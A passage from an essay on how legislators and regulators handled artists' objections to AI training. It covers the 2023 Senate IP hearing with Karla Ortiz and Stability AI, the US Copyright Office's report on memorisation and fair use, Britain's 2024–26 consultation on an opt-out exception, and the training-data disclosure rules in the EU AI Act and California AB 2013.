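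No senator asked her about any of this, or asked anyone whether a model contains pictures. Senator Coons asked Brooks whether Stability AI paid the people whose work it used, and Brooks talked about the size and diversity of the data. When Senator Hirono asked again, Brooks said that for the initial training "there is no arrangement in place." Hirono asked Ortiz whether that was wrong, and Ortiz replied, "One hundred percent, Senator." The senators got the facts behind the complaints about consent and pay from the company's own representative, without needing to discuss the model's weights.

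They did need some technical knowledge to judge opt-outs, which took up much of the hearing, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Senate IP Subcommittee’s AI Hearing*. Brooks said that Stability AI had received opt-out requests for more than 160 million images and would leave them out of future training. Ortiz objected that a trained model cannot forget. She then said, "I am an artist. I have no idea on this," and explained that she was relying on machine-learning experts.

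Senator Padilla asked Brooks to explain how a system could unlearn a picture, "not just process" but technically. Brooks answered that Stability AI removed the picture from the dataset and trained again. He added that some new releases were only adjusted versions of older models and might keep the same basic knowledge. His answer supported Ortiz and meant that an opt-out might not fully affect even the next model. Like most people learning about a technology they don't build, Ortiz had got this right by asking people who knew.

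Ortiz proposed that developers start with works in the public domain and license anything else. She also wanted companies to be required to disclose their training data, people to have the right to sue companies that trained on their data without consent, and a role in regulation for artists and for technical experts who had not worked for AI companies. After the hearing, Senator Tillis asked her in writing which foreign policies the United States should adopt or avoid. Ortiz (2023) answered in *Questions from Senator Tillis for Karla Ortiz* that AI companies should obey the same laws as everyone else.

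The senators therefore treated Ortiz both as a witness to harm and as someone with policies to propose. But one artist could not represent the whole range of opinion. Ortiz said that she would not want to license her work to an AI, while 82 of the artists in Lovato's survey would have donated theirs. The official transcript also misnames Greg Rutkowski as "Frederic Koski" in the passage where she complains that artists get no credit.

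### Comments to the Copyright Office

In August 2023 the U.S. Copyright Office asked the public about AI and copyright, and received more than 10,000 comments. In its report on training, released in May 2025, the Office had to deal with a dispute the senators had left alone, over whether a model contains copies of its training data. Google told the Office that it does not. OpenAI attributed the opposite view to "a common and unfortunate misperception of the technology". The News/Media Alliance, a publishers' group, replied that if a model can produce near-identical copies, the effect is the same as if it had kept them, whatever the technical process.

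The Office did not accept that the companies' critics had simply misunderstood. It pointed out in a note that AI researchers had long praised language models for their ability to "implicitly store and retrieve knowledge". It then drew on Cooper and Grimmelmann's explanation that the patterns a model learns can range from very general to specific enough to reproduce a single work.

Meta had cited a study in which a language model memorised about 1% of its training data. The U.S. Copyright Office checked the study and noted that the dataset held more than 200 million documents, so even 1% might not be trivial. The Office also quoted the advocacy group Public Knowledge's argument from file size, but it applies its own test to one work at a time.

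The Office's example was a photograph that Carlini and his colleagues had extracted from Stable Diffusion. Given only the name "Ann Graham Lotz", the model produces a nearly identical copy of a portrait from its training data. The Office reasoned, as Cooper and Grimmelmann do, that the picture must come from the weights. It found "a strong argument" that anyone who copies those weights also copies the portrait. But it rejected the broader theory that weights copy everything used to train them, because weights copy a work only if they retain a substantial amount of its protected expression.

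Downloading pictures for training is a separate act of copying, and most commenters accepted this or did not dispute it. The copying may still be fair use. The Copyright Office thought that training on a large and varied dataset would "often be transformative", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025). This helps developers, but does not decide whether their use is fair.

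In its discussion of memorisation and weights, the U.S. Copyright Office's report cites companies, trade groups and academics but no individual artists. That is reasonable, because experiments can answer this question better than testimony can. The report gives memorisation about two pages, the effect on markets about 13 and licensing more than 20. Its introduction presents both the fear that developers will use artists' "entire bodies of works" against their will and the fear that licensing would throttle the technology. The report treats creators as one side in a policy dispute, though organisations that can afford lawyers mostly speak for them.

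It is unclear how much influence the report will have. The Office released it the day after the Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress, who oversees the Office, and the day before the administration reportedly fired the Office's head. The Office labelled the document a "pre-publication version" and promised a final one soon, but none had appeared by July (HHR Art Law, 2025).

### The British consultation

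Between December 2024 and February 2025, the British government asked for opinions on four options: leaving copyright law unchanged, requiring licences for all AI training, allowing training without permission, or allowing it unless the owner opted out. It preferred the last, combined with rules on disclosure. The government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the consultation received 11,520 responses and that most respondents rejected the preferred option.

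Most of the responses came from copyright owners and the creative industries, and many repeated or built on template letters that campaigners had sent round. Templates help people who object to training but couldn't explain an exception for data mining, and those who used them may well have read them and agreed with every word. But copies of a letter add no new arguments, and their number depends partly on how well the campaigners organised. The responses are therefore good evidence that a large group cared about the issue, but not of what proportion of artists held each view.

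The UK government said officials read every response so they could consider the arguments as well as the numbers. Creative workers said opting out under the plan would be impractical, which fits the evidence that many artists have never heard of robots.txt or cannot edit it. Some AI developers and researchers also disliked the plan, but because they thought it was stricter than other countries' rules and would not attract companies to Britain.

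In March 2026 the government dropped its preference for the opt-out. It did not choose another option, and the law firm Osborne Clarke pointed out that all the options remained open. The government said it would not change copyright law until it was confident that a reform would work for both creators and the economy. A House of Lords committee had published its own report on the subject twelve days earlier, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Artists had helped to stop a plan that would have made it easier to train models without permission, but they had not won a rule against such training.

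The government's report describes models as turning works into "statistical representations of the world", which is much closer to the engineers' account than to the claim that models make collages. It also says that models could not learn without human creativity and may compete with the people they learn from. Officials evidently saw no conflict between describing the software correctly and accepting artists' complaint about competition as legitimate. The consultation came closest of all these forums to treating artists as a party to a negotiation.

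### What developers have to disclose

Disclosure had wide support in both countries. Most respondents in Britain wanted developers to reveal their training data sources. Technology companies also supported transparency but wanted any commitments to be "high-level and industry-led". The UK government proposed working with industry on best practice for now, instead of passing a law. At the Senate hearing, Universal Music's Jeffrey Harleston said that it is hard to opt out if you don't know what a company has already opted in.

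The European Union and California have disclosure rules, which can give artists facts they could not learn by reading about diffusion. In 2023, Senator Coons said the EU's plans would require companies to publish the copyrighted materials they had used, but the law that followed requires much less.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can include large image generators, to publish a summary of their training content. On the official form, developers name the main public datasets and list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. California's Assembly Bill 2013, which applied from January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to provide a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop them, including where the data came from, roughly how many items there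 were, and whether any were under copyright.

Suppose the illustrator keeps twenty of her fox pictures on ArtStation and twenty on her own website. A European summary might list ArtStation, and she could reasonably suspect that the developer had used some of her pictures there. Her own site would almost certainly be too small to appear. A Californian summary might confirm that the data included copyrighted works, which she would already have guessed. Neither law requires the developer to tell her whether it used a particular picture or to test what the weights have memorised.

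These summaries also reveal less than LAION did voluntarily in 2022, when it published the web address and caption of every image in its collection. They may still help a picture agency with thousands of works on one large site, or a lawyer deciding which company to sue. An illustrator would get more from a right to ask a developer about her own pictures. Developers may be able to answer, since major ones reportedly often keep their training datasets for future projects, according to the U.S. Copyright Office.
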